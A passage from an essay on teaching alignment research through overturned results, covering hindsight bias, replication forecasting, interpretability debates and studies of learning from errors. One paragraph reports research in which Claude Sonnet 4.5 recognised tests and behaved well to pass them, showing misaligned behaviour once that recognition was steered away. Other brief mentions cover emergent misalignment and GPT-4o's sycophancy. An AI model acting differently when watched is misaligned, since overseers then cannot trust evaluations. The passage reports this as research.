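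In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, students also overestimated what other people had known, which matters for judging the original researchers fairly.

Fischhoff allows that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. A student who sees a method fail because nobody ran a baseline may be right to look for baselines more carefully in future. But the student would be wrong to believe that the missing baseline would have seemed just as important before the failure.

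*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff of how people judge research. All participants read descriptions of experimental designs. Some also learned the results, while others considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked informed participants to explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

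The number of reasons people have to give for a different outcome may affect how likely they think it was. In a 2002 experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, people who gave two thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently judged the alternative more likely. People who had to give ten judged it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of so many as a sign that the alternative was implausible. Explanations can also strengthen hindsight bias. In a 1995 study of research on teaching methods, people rated results as more obvious when they came with an explanation. A case study of a reversal usually includes both the outcome and a tidy explanation for it.

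These findings have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only one replication of the 1977 study, which succeeded with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025.

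Munnich and colleagues found little sign of hindsight bias in 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. They suggest that their procedure may have removed it, because every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before rating the real one. That is possible, but they had no group that skipped this step, and a similar exercise in 1977 reduced the bias without removing it. Hindsight bias is probably real in many settings, but its size in a class reading alignment papers is unknown.

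### How well people forecast replications

Forecasts avoid hindsight bias because people commit to them before the outcome exists. Psychologists have collected many forecasts about which published findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) describes how Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. The new samples were on average about five times as large as the originals. The team found significant evidence for the original result in 13 cases, and the effects averaged about half their original size.

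Before the replications, other researchers bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, where a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the probability of success. The markets were right about 18 of the 21 studies, or 86%. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 13, or 62%, so the markets did clearly better, though the sample is small.

A newer test was less encouraging. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic findings in social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong had set out to replicate. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, but 57% did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 across earlier projects. Average survey forecasts had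 a correlation of 0.26, with an interval that included zero. The team had not registered its analysis in advance, and eight of the studies had complicated criteria for success, which may have made them harder to predict.

Forecasters in the earlier projects were also too optimistic, by about 14 percentage points in the markets. Researchers seem to have some idea of which results are weak, but they also seem to trust published work too much overall.

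Expertise helps in predicting which findings will replicate, but it is not essential. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were told how strong the original evidence was. This is some of the best support for teaching students to look at the evidence, because one relevant fact about it improved the predictions of people with no special training.

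Without that fact, they had to rely mainly on whether a finding sounded plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the study's conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Emergent misalignment was counterintuitive but did replicate. Implausibility can lower the odds that a finding will replicate without settling any individual case, so a student who rejected every implausible result would have missed an important one.

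### Forecasting the results of AI research

AI researchers have recently run similar tests in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), people and models read descriptions of two competing methods and predicted which had done better on most of the benchmarks. Working in groups of five, 25 experts in natural language processing judged a total of 45 pairs on topics they knew. The majority view in each group was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on 6,000 past comparisons and could search for related papers scored 64.4%.

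The team also scored the best expert on each topic, at 60.0%. That is a generous estimate, because they picked the best experts by their scores on the same questions. But the model's lead is also uncertain. Out of 45 pairs, the majority got 22 right, the best experts 27 and the model 29, and each score has a sampling error of about seven percentage points. The majority's poor result is more convincing than the model's lead over the best experts. The model clearly did learn something, since it scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

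The experts may have had little shared judgement to pool. Each agreed with the group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. This fits the disagreement Baig and colleagues found among AI safety researchers over research proposals.

Wen and colleagues also report that complex mathematics often misled the experts. They tested this on pairs in which the more mathematical method had lost. Anyone who gives a method any credit for its mathematics will do badly on these pairs, even if mathematics is a good guide for them overall. A fair test also needs pairs in which the more mathematical method won, just as a test of warning signs needs successes. The team ran a test with both kinds of pairs on its model and found only a slight bias.

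In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. In both studies, a model improved a great deal by learning from past outcomes. Explanations added less. Mule and colleagues' best model that gave reasons scored 71.35%, and training GPT-4.1 on its own explanations left it near 48%.

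Students would not necessarily improve in the same way. The models trained on thousands of pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so they could learn how common a feature was in both, which students can't learn from five stories of failure.

Some outcomes are also partly random. *TasteVal* (2026) asks models to predict the scores of AI experiments before anyone runs them. A simple method, predicting that an experiment will match the best score so far, has an average error of 0.561 on the paper's measure. When the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, the scores varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. More than a third of the simple method's error is therefore unavoidable, and a teacher who marks a forecast by one outcome will sometimes penalise good reasoning.

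*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to alignment research. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether a model will develop a particular failure after a particular kind of fine-tuning. They cover 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading language models were not naturally good at answering these questions. Emergent misalignment was well known by then, so knowing that narrow training can have broad effects was apparently not enough to predict when it will.

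### What carries over to alignment research

None of these studies asked people to forecast the kind of reversal that happened in the five cases. Psychology replications usually fail because the effect does not appear again, whereas in the alignment cases most of the original numbers were reproducible and the problem was what people inferred from them. Traders in 2022 could have bet correctly that CCS would again average about 71% without learning whether it had found truth.

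The AI forecasting studies have a related limitation because they take the correct answer from published results. In the original CCS paper, CCS beat PCA, so a forecaster who predicted that would have been scored as correct, even though the narrow margin was the problem. Wen and colleagues also excluded papers about "rethinking" or "understanding", which probably removed much interpretability research and many papers that criticise earlier work.

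To forecast a reversal in alignment, someone first has to name the comparison that could cause it, such as whether a random network gets similar label scores or whether edits work equally well in layers that tracing did not pick out. Once a question is this specific, many people could probably make a reasonable guess. Casper's predictions about SAEs were useful because several of them named the competing method. In the psychology markets, the organisers supplied the question, so the traders' high accuracy doesn't show that they could have thought of it themselves.

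Hoogeveen and colleagues' participants predicted replications more accurately when they knew how strongly the data supported the original effect. In interpretability, the nearest equivalent clue may be the margin by which a new method beats the best simple one, which was two percentage points for CCS. Nobody has tested whether that margin predicts reversals, and some papers lack the comparison needed to calculate it.

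People judging alignment results may not be as consistently optimistic as the psychology forecasters were. Many alignment researchers were too generous to CCS and SAEs, but many readers also accepted the first version of the random-transformer critique too quickly. A student taught only to lower every estimate would have made the second mistake.

Alignment research also lacks a sample like the one Camerer and colleagues used. They tried to repeat a main finding from every eligible paper in two journals over six years, so their 62% applies to that whole group. The alignment cases became known because they were reversed, so they can't show how often reversals happen. Researchers could measure that rate by taking every interpretability paper from one conference, recording each paper's warning signs, and then running the same few baselines and controls on all of them. This would once have taken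 years, but a language model can now write many of the baselines, as Ellington and colleagues showed.

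## Arguments for and against teaching reversals as lessons in judgement

Nobody has shown that the warning signs from the five cases predict reversals, so a teacher can't yet give students a tested checklist. There may still be good reasons to teach the cases, mostly that they show new researchers things they would otherwise not see. The main objections come from a debate among interpretability researchers about how to do research. Few of these researchers were thinking about classrooms, but their positions affect what a class should try to teach.

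### What students miss when they read only successes

In his 2025 advice to new researchers, Nanda calls published papers a biased dataset. He warns beginners against assuming that authors had a good reason for everything they did, and he thinks many papers are false. He suggests predicting a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them, then asking what else the authors could have tried.

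When a paper has been overturned, students who guess its results before reading them can also guess the result of the comparison it left out. For example, after guessing how well contrast-consistent search performed, they can guess how well an untrained probe would do and look up the answer in Roger's post.

Students probably won't find many reversals on their own. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) that has only 2% as many citations as the original. They also describe a new training algorithm that seemed to beat the standard one, but only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who discovered this thought the field would not value a paper about it and reported it only on Twitter. Much of the harm falls on beginners. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that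 junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous lab's work may face unfair criticism and start to doubt themselves. A student who knows that famous results sometimes fail can consider whether the original work is at fault.

The fullest argument about teaching itself comes from school science. Allchin (2012), in *Teaching the Nature of Science through Scientific Errors*, compares leaving out errors to teaching medicine without disease. He argues that scientists developed most of their methods in response to particular mistakes, so students understand a method better when they know the mistake behind it. For example, doctors adopted blind trials because of the placebo effect. Similarly, a student who has seen saliency maps barely change on a network that has learned nothing knows why anyone would run that test. Allchin supports his argument with historical examples, not with an experiment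 on students.

### Simple methods and concrete tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, turns similar lessons into advice on research practice. The team recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a longer-term goal. A proxy task is worth using if success on it would convince the researcher that they had moved closer to that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

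The team uses its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an example of what can go wrong. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, although nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough. Nanda admitted in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had learned little in the first half of that year. The team made faster progress once it asked what SAEs could be used for.

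Its main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The DeepMind team says it would once have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier, but a single pair of prompts worked best. The team also considers it possible, though unlikely, that the subtracted direction itself contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal.

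This advice supports teaching reversals only if students who read about a missing baseline later remember to run one. The experience of two junior researchers suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025) that it was discouraging to see stronger baselines erase their promising results, "because we really wanted SAEs to win". They presumably knew about baselines already, and the difficult part was looking for a better one when they had the result they wanted. Students reading about someone else's method don't face the same temptation to stop looking.

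### Room for exploration

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), give a reason to worry about a class that teaches students to demand baselines. Most researchers were trained in mature fields, where people already know what to measure. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what to measure, so Olah and Jermyn think this training may give them the wrong instincts. Biologists, for example, had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Olah and Jermyn complain that some papers measure a metric carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They describe making a similar mistake themselves, when a change to SAE training looked promising in summary statistics until they examined the features.

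This argument is about research practice, but it also applies to teaching. Students who learn to ask for a score and a baseline may dismiss a strange observation that nobody yet knows how to measure.

However, the cases can also teach students to distrust scores. Average label scores made random and trained language models look alike, but people could see the difference by reading the features. Olah and Jermyn's own standard also includes something close to a control. They trust a pattern if it is too complex to be noise and could only have come from the object under study. They warn that some saliency maps fail the second condition because their structure mostly comes from the image. Running the method on a random network is one way to check that condition.

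Potts, who co-authored AxBench, disagreed in 2026, arguing that without benchmarks, people hear about ideas because they are fashionable or come from prominent groups. In his view, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions, and a good benchmark score can get people to consider an unfamiliar idea. Potts began his career in linguistics, where he says people still joke that Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" of 1995 has never become more than a program. He shares the worry that benchmarks encourage small improvements to old ideas, but his team built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so he thinks a large company could produce new benchmarks all the time. He acknowledges his own interest in the matter, since academic groups like his mostly get noticed through benchmarks.

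David Bau, one of the researchers behind causal tracing, responded to the DeepMind post in a talk that he published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In his example, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles around 1600, and Galileo used their glass to build a telescope. He showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed, added some of this context to the story and conceded that some questions matter more than others.

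The DeepMind team had already accepted part of Bau's point, saying that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that some of the field should work this way. It asks explorers to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could validate their findings. It also describes a successful group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that uses objective tasks mainly at the end of a project. The DeepMind team attributes the group's success partly to early access to new models and partly to great research taste. It doubts that many of its readers have these advantages, and beginners certainly do not.

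The best answer to Bau for teaching is probably that exploring and making a claim require different standards. Galileo needed no baseline to look at Jupiter, but he had to watch the points of light move over several nights before he could say they were moons. The five cases went wrong at the claim stage, so a class can ask for stronger evidence for claims without discouraging exploration.

### Verdicts that change

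A lesson based on a recent reversal may go out of date. A class that learned in 2025 that SAEs steer badly would have needed a correction after the partial rebuttal of May 2026. A wrong theory can also lead to useful work. *Studying early stage science research program introduction* gives the example of Luigi Galvani, whose theory of animal electricity was wrong but whose work led to the first battery. Its author thinks this would have been hard to predict.

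Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end and considered reinforcement learning deeply unfashionable. Both became central to AI, so he worries about steering people away from a topic that later turns out to matter. But his examples include only ideas that recovered, and a fair count would include the unfashionable ones that never did. Olah raised the same problem in *Research Taste Exercises*. Another researcher had told him that most of his best work began with ideas everybody called useless, and Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias.

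It is also hard to tell which of a method's flaws are permanent. Smith and colleagues, who scaled back DeepMind's SAE research, said they could not confidently distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones and might return to SAEs if someone made enough progress. The tests may also be flawed, since even a perfect SAE might detect a known concept less well than an ordinary probe.

A teacher can deal with much of this by attaching each verdict to a specific claim and a date. For example, an ordinary probe beat the available SAEs at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 in early 2025, and building a better SAE won't change that. Potts also recommends judging claim by claim, and he does this with his own field, interpretability. He is optimistic about it, but he points out that, as far as the public knows, developers detected and fixed the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o without using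 it.

Allchin adds that claiming a scientist made an error also requires evidence. Students should therefore examine the refutation as carefully as the original paper. If the verdict changes later, the teacher can use that change as another example.

### Learning judgement or learning fashion

Potts argued in 2026 that the field abandoned SAEs as irrationally as it had adopted them. For about ten months, he said, people talked as though SAEs and interpretability were the same thing, and he often met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. Most negative results had little effect until influential SAE researchers reported their own, and then opinion changed abruptly. Potts compared this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves. He thinks the evidence had always justified pursuing a range of approaches.

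Some deference to insiders was reasonable. The AxBench team was promoting a competing method, whereas Smith and colleagues had invested heavily in SAEs and expected them to win, so people had less reason to suspect Smith's team of bias against SAEs. But a student who learns from this episode only that SAEs are no longer worth pursuing has learned which researchers to follow, and will have to be told what to believe when opinion changes again.

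*Two rules for good research taste* shows how easily experience can turn into a list of things to avoid. Its author spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning before deciding that it would never work, and drew a usable rule from this, which is to distrust any approach that requires a lot of mathematics but has few impressive results. The author also lists other disfavoured approaches, including neuro-symbolic AI and probabilistic programming languages, mostly without giving evidence against them. A student who memorises this list can't notice exceptions as someone with the author's experience can, such as the small one described in a footnote, where averaging Bayesian models did help. The author would probably agree, since the essay says that taste can't be passed on effectively without direct experience.

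Allchin's answer is to teach specific kinds of error. He argues that general scepticism can turn into aimless disbelief, while a scientist who suspects a particular mistake knows what to look for. Whether lessons about error make students cynical is an empirical question. In one of Kantamneni and Engels's experiments, the SAE probe used the whole text while its competitors used only the last token. A student who understands why that comparison was unfair can look for the same mistake in a paper about any method. To test whether students have learned to do this or have learned only which methods are in fashion, a teacher could hand out a weak paper about a currently popular method, such as linear probes. Students who have learned only what is in fashion will probably accept the paper.

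### Fairness to researchers who were wrong

Allchin found that popular books on scientific error, with titles such as *Scientific Blunders*, mostly treat it as embarrassing and funny. Scholarly accounts sometimes suffer from hindsight bias, because their writers judge past scientists with knowledge that nobody had at the time. Yet scientists can follow the right methods and still reach a wrong conclusion. In one of Allchin's examples, Robert Millikan published an incorrect charge for the electron because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Other scientists relied on his value to calculate Avogadro's number, then the distances between atoms in salt crystals, then the wavelengths of X-rays. Five Nobel Prize winners made errors in this chain.

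Most of the researchers in the alignment cases are still working, and some students will end up as their colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that informal accusations can damage the reputations of people whose work was sound, and they want authors to help review critiques of their papers. A teacher can do something similar by assigning the authors' replies, such as Burns's answers to Roger. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe the opposite unfairness, where authors can dismiss a valid criticism on social media because their paper has passed peer review and the criticism hasn't.

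One can also defend a bet while criticising its execution. Smith and colleagues thought the large investment in SAEs made most sense when there was still hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. In its later post, Google DeepMind's team regretted "significant tactical errors", mainly in how it had measured progress.

Using researchers' accounts of their own mistakes avoids much of the unfairness. Allchin thinks such stories make scientists seem more human and might attract students to science, although he offers no data. But researchers choose which mistakes to describe, and usually draw a lesson that supports their current view. DeepMind's team and Olah and Jermyn both admit that summary statistics about SAEs misled them. The DeepMind team concluded that researchers should test methods on practical tasks, while Olah and Jermyn concluded that researchers should look more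 closely at the features, so a class that read only one account would miss the other lesson.

### Where the sides differ

Both groups say researchers fool themselves easily. They disagree mainly about what kind of evidence researchers should use to correct their mistakes. The DeepMind team wants success on a task that makes sense to people outside interpretability. Olah and Jermyn are willing to rely on a detailed and striking pattern first and develop measurements later.

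Leo Gao of OpenAI takes a third position in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants to understand neural networks completely, a goal the DeepMind team has given up, but he agrees that the field needs good feedback. He would test understanding directly, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model still performs as well. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The DeepMind team would judge the same work by its practical usefulness. A teacher who presents failure on a practical task as a refutation of a whole method is therefore siding with DeepMind, perhaps without noticing.

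They also disagree about how many researchers should explore freely. The DeepMind team thinks researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies because they enjoy it, while Bau wants to protect such work. One commenter on the DeepMind post went further, arguing that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Nobody in this debate has counted how many people do each kind of work, and the DeepMind team admits it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious interpretability is overcrowded. Reversals can't settle the disagreement because they show how people misread evidence rather than which problems deserve attention.

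The most important disagreement for teachers is over whether students can learn judgement from other people's mistakes. Allchin thinks they can if a teacher guides them through historical cases without revealing the outcome too early. *Two rules for good research taste* argues that only broad patterns can be passed on this way. Kantamneni and Engels learned to value strong baselines when results they cared about did not hold up, and teachers would have to try their story with a class to find out whether reading it has any of the same effect.

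## What students learn from studying errors

Most students will read about overturned results rather than have their own overturned, but reading may still help. In one experiment, students who observed another student's entire failed attempt at a problem did better after the lesson that followed than students who had attempted the problem themselves. Many more experiments have tested erroneous examples, often in school mathematics, and a few studies have followed students through courses that use real research papers.

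### Why an error might help some students more than others

*The influence of the order and congruency* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) describes two theories that make opposite predictions about erroneous examples. According to one of them, cascade theory, people learn when they get stuck, think about why, and repair the gap in their knowledge. A student who is asked why a correct step is correct can more or less trust the printed answer, but explaining why a step is wrong requires working out when the rule applies and when it doesn't.

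Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory. An expert sees a familiar procedure as one item, but a beginner has to keep track of each part separately. If beginners also have to find a mistake, explain it and work out the right step, they may have no capacity left for learning. They may also miss the mistake, and so never get stuck. For example, a student who has never heard of principal component analysis can read the results of contrast-consistent search (CCS) without noticing anything odd.

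Both theories could be right for different students. Große and Renkl (2007) tested this with probability problems. They measured what students already knew, then gave some of them only correct solutions and others an equal mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Students who knew little learned more from the correct solutions, while those who knew more learned more from the mixture. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016), in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?*, add that the advanced students' advantage was on far transfer, meaning problems unlike the ones they had studied. Große and Renkl also found that highlighting the errors helped the novices significantly but made no difference to the advanced students, who could presumably find the errors anyway.

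In its simplest form, the benefit of erroneous examples depends on a student's earlier test score, $K$, like this:

$$\text{benefit} = c + dK$$

Suppose $c$ is −10 and $d$ is 0.2 (invented numbers). A student who starts with a score of 20 loses 6 points by studying errors, and one who starts with 80 gains 6. In a class with an average score of 50, the average benefit is zero, even though the choice of material matters to nearly every student.

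Later studies only partly agree with this pattern. Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) found it when they compared the pupils who knew most with those who knew least, but not when they analysed all the pupils. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students programs with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. The errors improved the test scores of students with more prior knowledge and had no effect on the others. Barbieri and Booth (2016) found nearly the opposite in algebra, where only students with less knowledge benefited. However, they compared incorrect examples with a combination of correct examples and ordinary problem solving, so it is unclear which of the two was less effective than the incorrect examples. Three further studies in Wesenberg and colleagues' review found no effect of prior knowledge, though two of them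 split students into two groups, which makes such an effect harder to detect.

Beginners therefore probably need more help with errors. The case for pointing out the error is stronger than the case for withholding erroneous examples altogether, because students no longer have to find the error but still have to explain it.

### Comparing wrong solutions with right ones

A teacher could also put the correct solution next to the wrong one. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning*, tested this with 74 fourth and fifth graders learning about the size of decimals. A typical mistake is to think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Durkin randomly assigned the pupils to compare either two correct solutions or a correct solution with an incorrect one. Those who saw the incorrect solutions learned the correct procedures better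 and remembered key concepts better. They also talked about correct concepts more often, which suggests that the errors directed their attention to the right ideas. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published this work in 2012.

In the same year Durkin completed a larger study for a doctoral dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*. In it, 342 pupils studied in pairs for about two hours. One group compared incorrect with correct examples, a second studied both kinds one after the other, and a third studied only correct examples. On average, the three groups did equally well on concepts and procedures and made errors based on misconceptions equally often. Pupils who started with few misconceptions learned procedures better when they studied the examples one after the other than when they compared them. After the lessons, about 36%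 of pupils were still highly confident when they gave wrong answers.

The second study had no group that compared two correct solutions, so it was not an exact repeat of the first. But it was over four times as large, and one of the original researchers ran it, so the benefit of incorrect examples for this topic is in dispute. A class on overturned results could use both studies as another case.

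Wesenberg and colleagues list seven studies that compared a mixture of correct and incorrect examples with correct examples alone, and the mixture did better in six. The list includes Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's smaller study but not the dissertation. If journals publish successes more readily than null results, a count of published studies will overstate the benefit of erroneous examples.

Wesenberg and colleagues tested whether the correct or the erroneous example should come first. They taught 83 university students mental arithmetic tricks from Vedic mathematics. The order made no difference to test performance. Students who saw the correct example first found the work less demanding, and those who saw the erroneous one first were better at judging how well they had learned.

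### The average effect

The most recent meta-analysis, *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025), combines 177 results from 42 papers. It expresses each as an effect size, $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average with erroneous examples} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

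The average effect was 0.136 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but small. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would add about two points. If one student from each group were picked at random, the one who had studied errors would have the higher score about 54% of the time.

The comparison groups in these studies either studied correct examples or solved problems themselves. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023), worked examples of all kinds improved mathematics scores, with an average effect size of 0.48. An erroneous example is also a worked example, with most of its steps already filled in, so when it beats problem solving, part of the advantage may come from the correct steps. Comparing it with correct examples is therefore a stricter test of whether the error itself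 helps.

Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in those that included incorrect ones. This seems to contradict the six studies that favoured a mixture, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison within one experiment, because the two groups of studies may also have differed in their pupils, topics and tests.

The two meta-analyses also differ on whether explanation helps. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Barbieri and colleagues found smaller benefits from worked examples when they came with prompts to explain. Perhaps students gain little by explaining a correct solution they already follow, but may learn the wrong lesson from an error they leave unexplained. A 2025 review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, covering 40 studies,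 supports the need for explanation. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary by the university UMPI for its teachers, the benefit depended strongly on prompts and feedback, as well as on task difficulty and students' prior knowledge.

Some individual studies measured more than test scores. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues divided 208 middle-school pupils into two groups. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional pupil's mistakes, and the other solved the same kinds of problem with feedback. According to the Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, the pupils who had studied mistakes did better on a delayed test and judged their own performance more accurately, but they liked the lesson less. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* also reports good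 results from unpleasant lessons. However, in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit for undergraduates who practised fractions with an online tutor.

The more accurate self-judgement may matter more for research than the extra points, because researchers constantly have to decide whether they understand something well enough to act on it. Students judged themselves more accurately both in this study and in Wesenberg and colleagues' experiment, where those who began by seeing an error made better estimates of their own learning. But studying errors doesn't always have this effect, as Durkin's overconfident pupils show.

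Practice at finding errors may also be useful in itself. Chen and colleagues used software with 20 tasks to teach university students to query databases. One group alternated worked examples with problems. For the other group, five of the ten worked examples contained errors to find and fix. Among novices who practised on errors, scores for correcting faulty queries rose from 39% to 88%, while the other novices' scores rose from 42% to 57%. There were only six novices in each group, and 38 of the 64 volunteers had dropped out before the final test. The two groups did not differ significantly on the test as a whole. Students probably improved most at the task they had practised. That matters less in alignment research than in a school subject, because finding flaws in other people's work is much of what a teacher of alignment research would want students to learn.

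Telling students about a mistake can also work. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that these texts had a consistent advantage over texts that only give the correct account. So a case study that reveals the outcome may still correct a specific false belief, such as the belief that a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact, but it gives students no practice at finding the next mistake.

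### Reading one laboratory's papers in order

Biology teachers have come closer to teaching research judgement with a method called CREATE, which stands for "Consider, Read, Elucidate hypotheses, Analyze and interpret data, Think of the next Experiment". As Crowther (2013) explains in *How can instructors help students read the primary literature?*, students read four articles from one laboratory's line of research. After each article they propose what to do next, and the following article shows them what the laboratory chose. Students get quick feedback on a choice that normally takes months to test, although a choice that differs from the laboratory's may have been just as good.

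*Teaching the process of science with primary literature* describes the method's use in ecology courses. The teachers hand out each article in pieces and at first remove the title, authors' names, journal and abstract, a technique that would suit famous alignment papers. Students have to interpret the data before they know what the researchers concluded or how prominent they were.

Hoskins, Stevens and Nehm (2007), in *Selective use of the primary literature transforms the classroom*, introduced CREATE and reported that students became better at reading and critically analysing data, understood research and researchers better, and took more interest in both. The paper's summary doesn't compare CREATE with another way of teaching. Undergraduates who spend a term analysing papers would probably improve with many methods, so the gains aren't evidence that predicting the next experiment helped.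 A later study, *The C.R.E.A.T.E. Approach to Primary Literature* (Hoskins, Lopatto and Stevens, 2011), relied, as its full title indicates, on students' ratings of their own ability, which may reflect confidence as much as skill.

Teachers have since used CREATE at many kinds of institution, and most reports have been good. But *A Modified CREATE Intervention Improves Student Cognitive and Affective Outcomes* acknowledges that some studies had results that didn't match the others, and suggests that some teachers may not have followed the method closely. That may be true, but it is an easy explanation for any study that fails.

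Reading more papers won't make up for missing background knowledge. *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers* suggests that even experienced researchers read more superficially outside their own field. It describes expecting undergraduates to read as professionals do as unrealistic, and recommends that teachers introduce the background in an easier form first. This fits the experiments in which novices needed help to find errors. A student who reads the sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers before learning what a linear probe is probably won't notice that a comparison with one is missing.

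### Reproducing published AI research

*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a course at the University of Amsterdam that is much closer to alignment research. About 150 master's students take it each year, after courses in machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and language processing. It lasts a month, and students take no other courses during that time.

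Students first practise on well-known papers. They read each one alone and ask what it claims, whether the experiments suit its research questions, and whether the evidence supports its answers. They discuss their assessments in small groups, and then an instructor goes through the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A different instructor leads each session to show that researchers can reasonably assess a paper in different ways.

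For the main project, each group of three or four students picks one paper from a list of 10 to 15 recent ones on topics such as fairness and transparency. They reimplement the method, rerun the experiments and report how far the original claims hold. If the original code is available, they must also extend the method. The instructors choose papers with at least one public dataset and experiments that fit on a single graphics card, and the teaching assistants read the papers in advance to check that each project is feasible.

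In the second year, the instructors encouraged groups to submit their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which assesses attempts to reproduce papers from major conferences. The challenge accepted 23 papers in 2021, and 9 of them came from this course. Acceptance is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because people outside the course made the decision. But a class of 150 makes roughly 40 to 50 groups, so about one group in five had a report accepted. Lucic and colleagues present the paper as a reflection on two years of teaching. There was no comparison group, and the students had already taken four relevant courses, so they might have written good reports without this one.

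An accepted report also measures a skill other than research taste, since it shows that students can find out whether a result holds by spending a month on it. A student with good research taste could say beforehand which result was most likely to fail, or which part of it to test first. The course could have measured this with little extra work by asking each group for a written prediction before it ran any code.

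The two skills may be related. Students who have to rebuild a method learn which choices the paper did not report. Lucic and colleagues note that most junior AI researchers begin by implementing existing methods as baselines anyway. Reproducing a paper also gives students some of the experience Kantamneni and Engels had, since a group that spends weeks on a method will probably want it to work.

### Telling students that published findings failed

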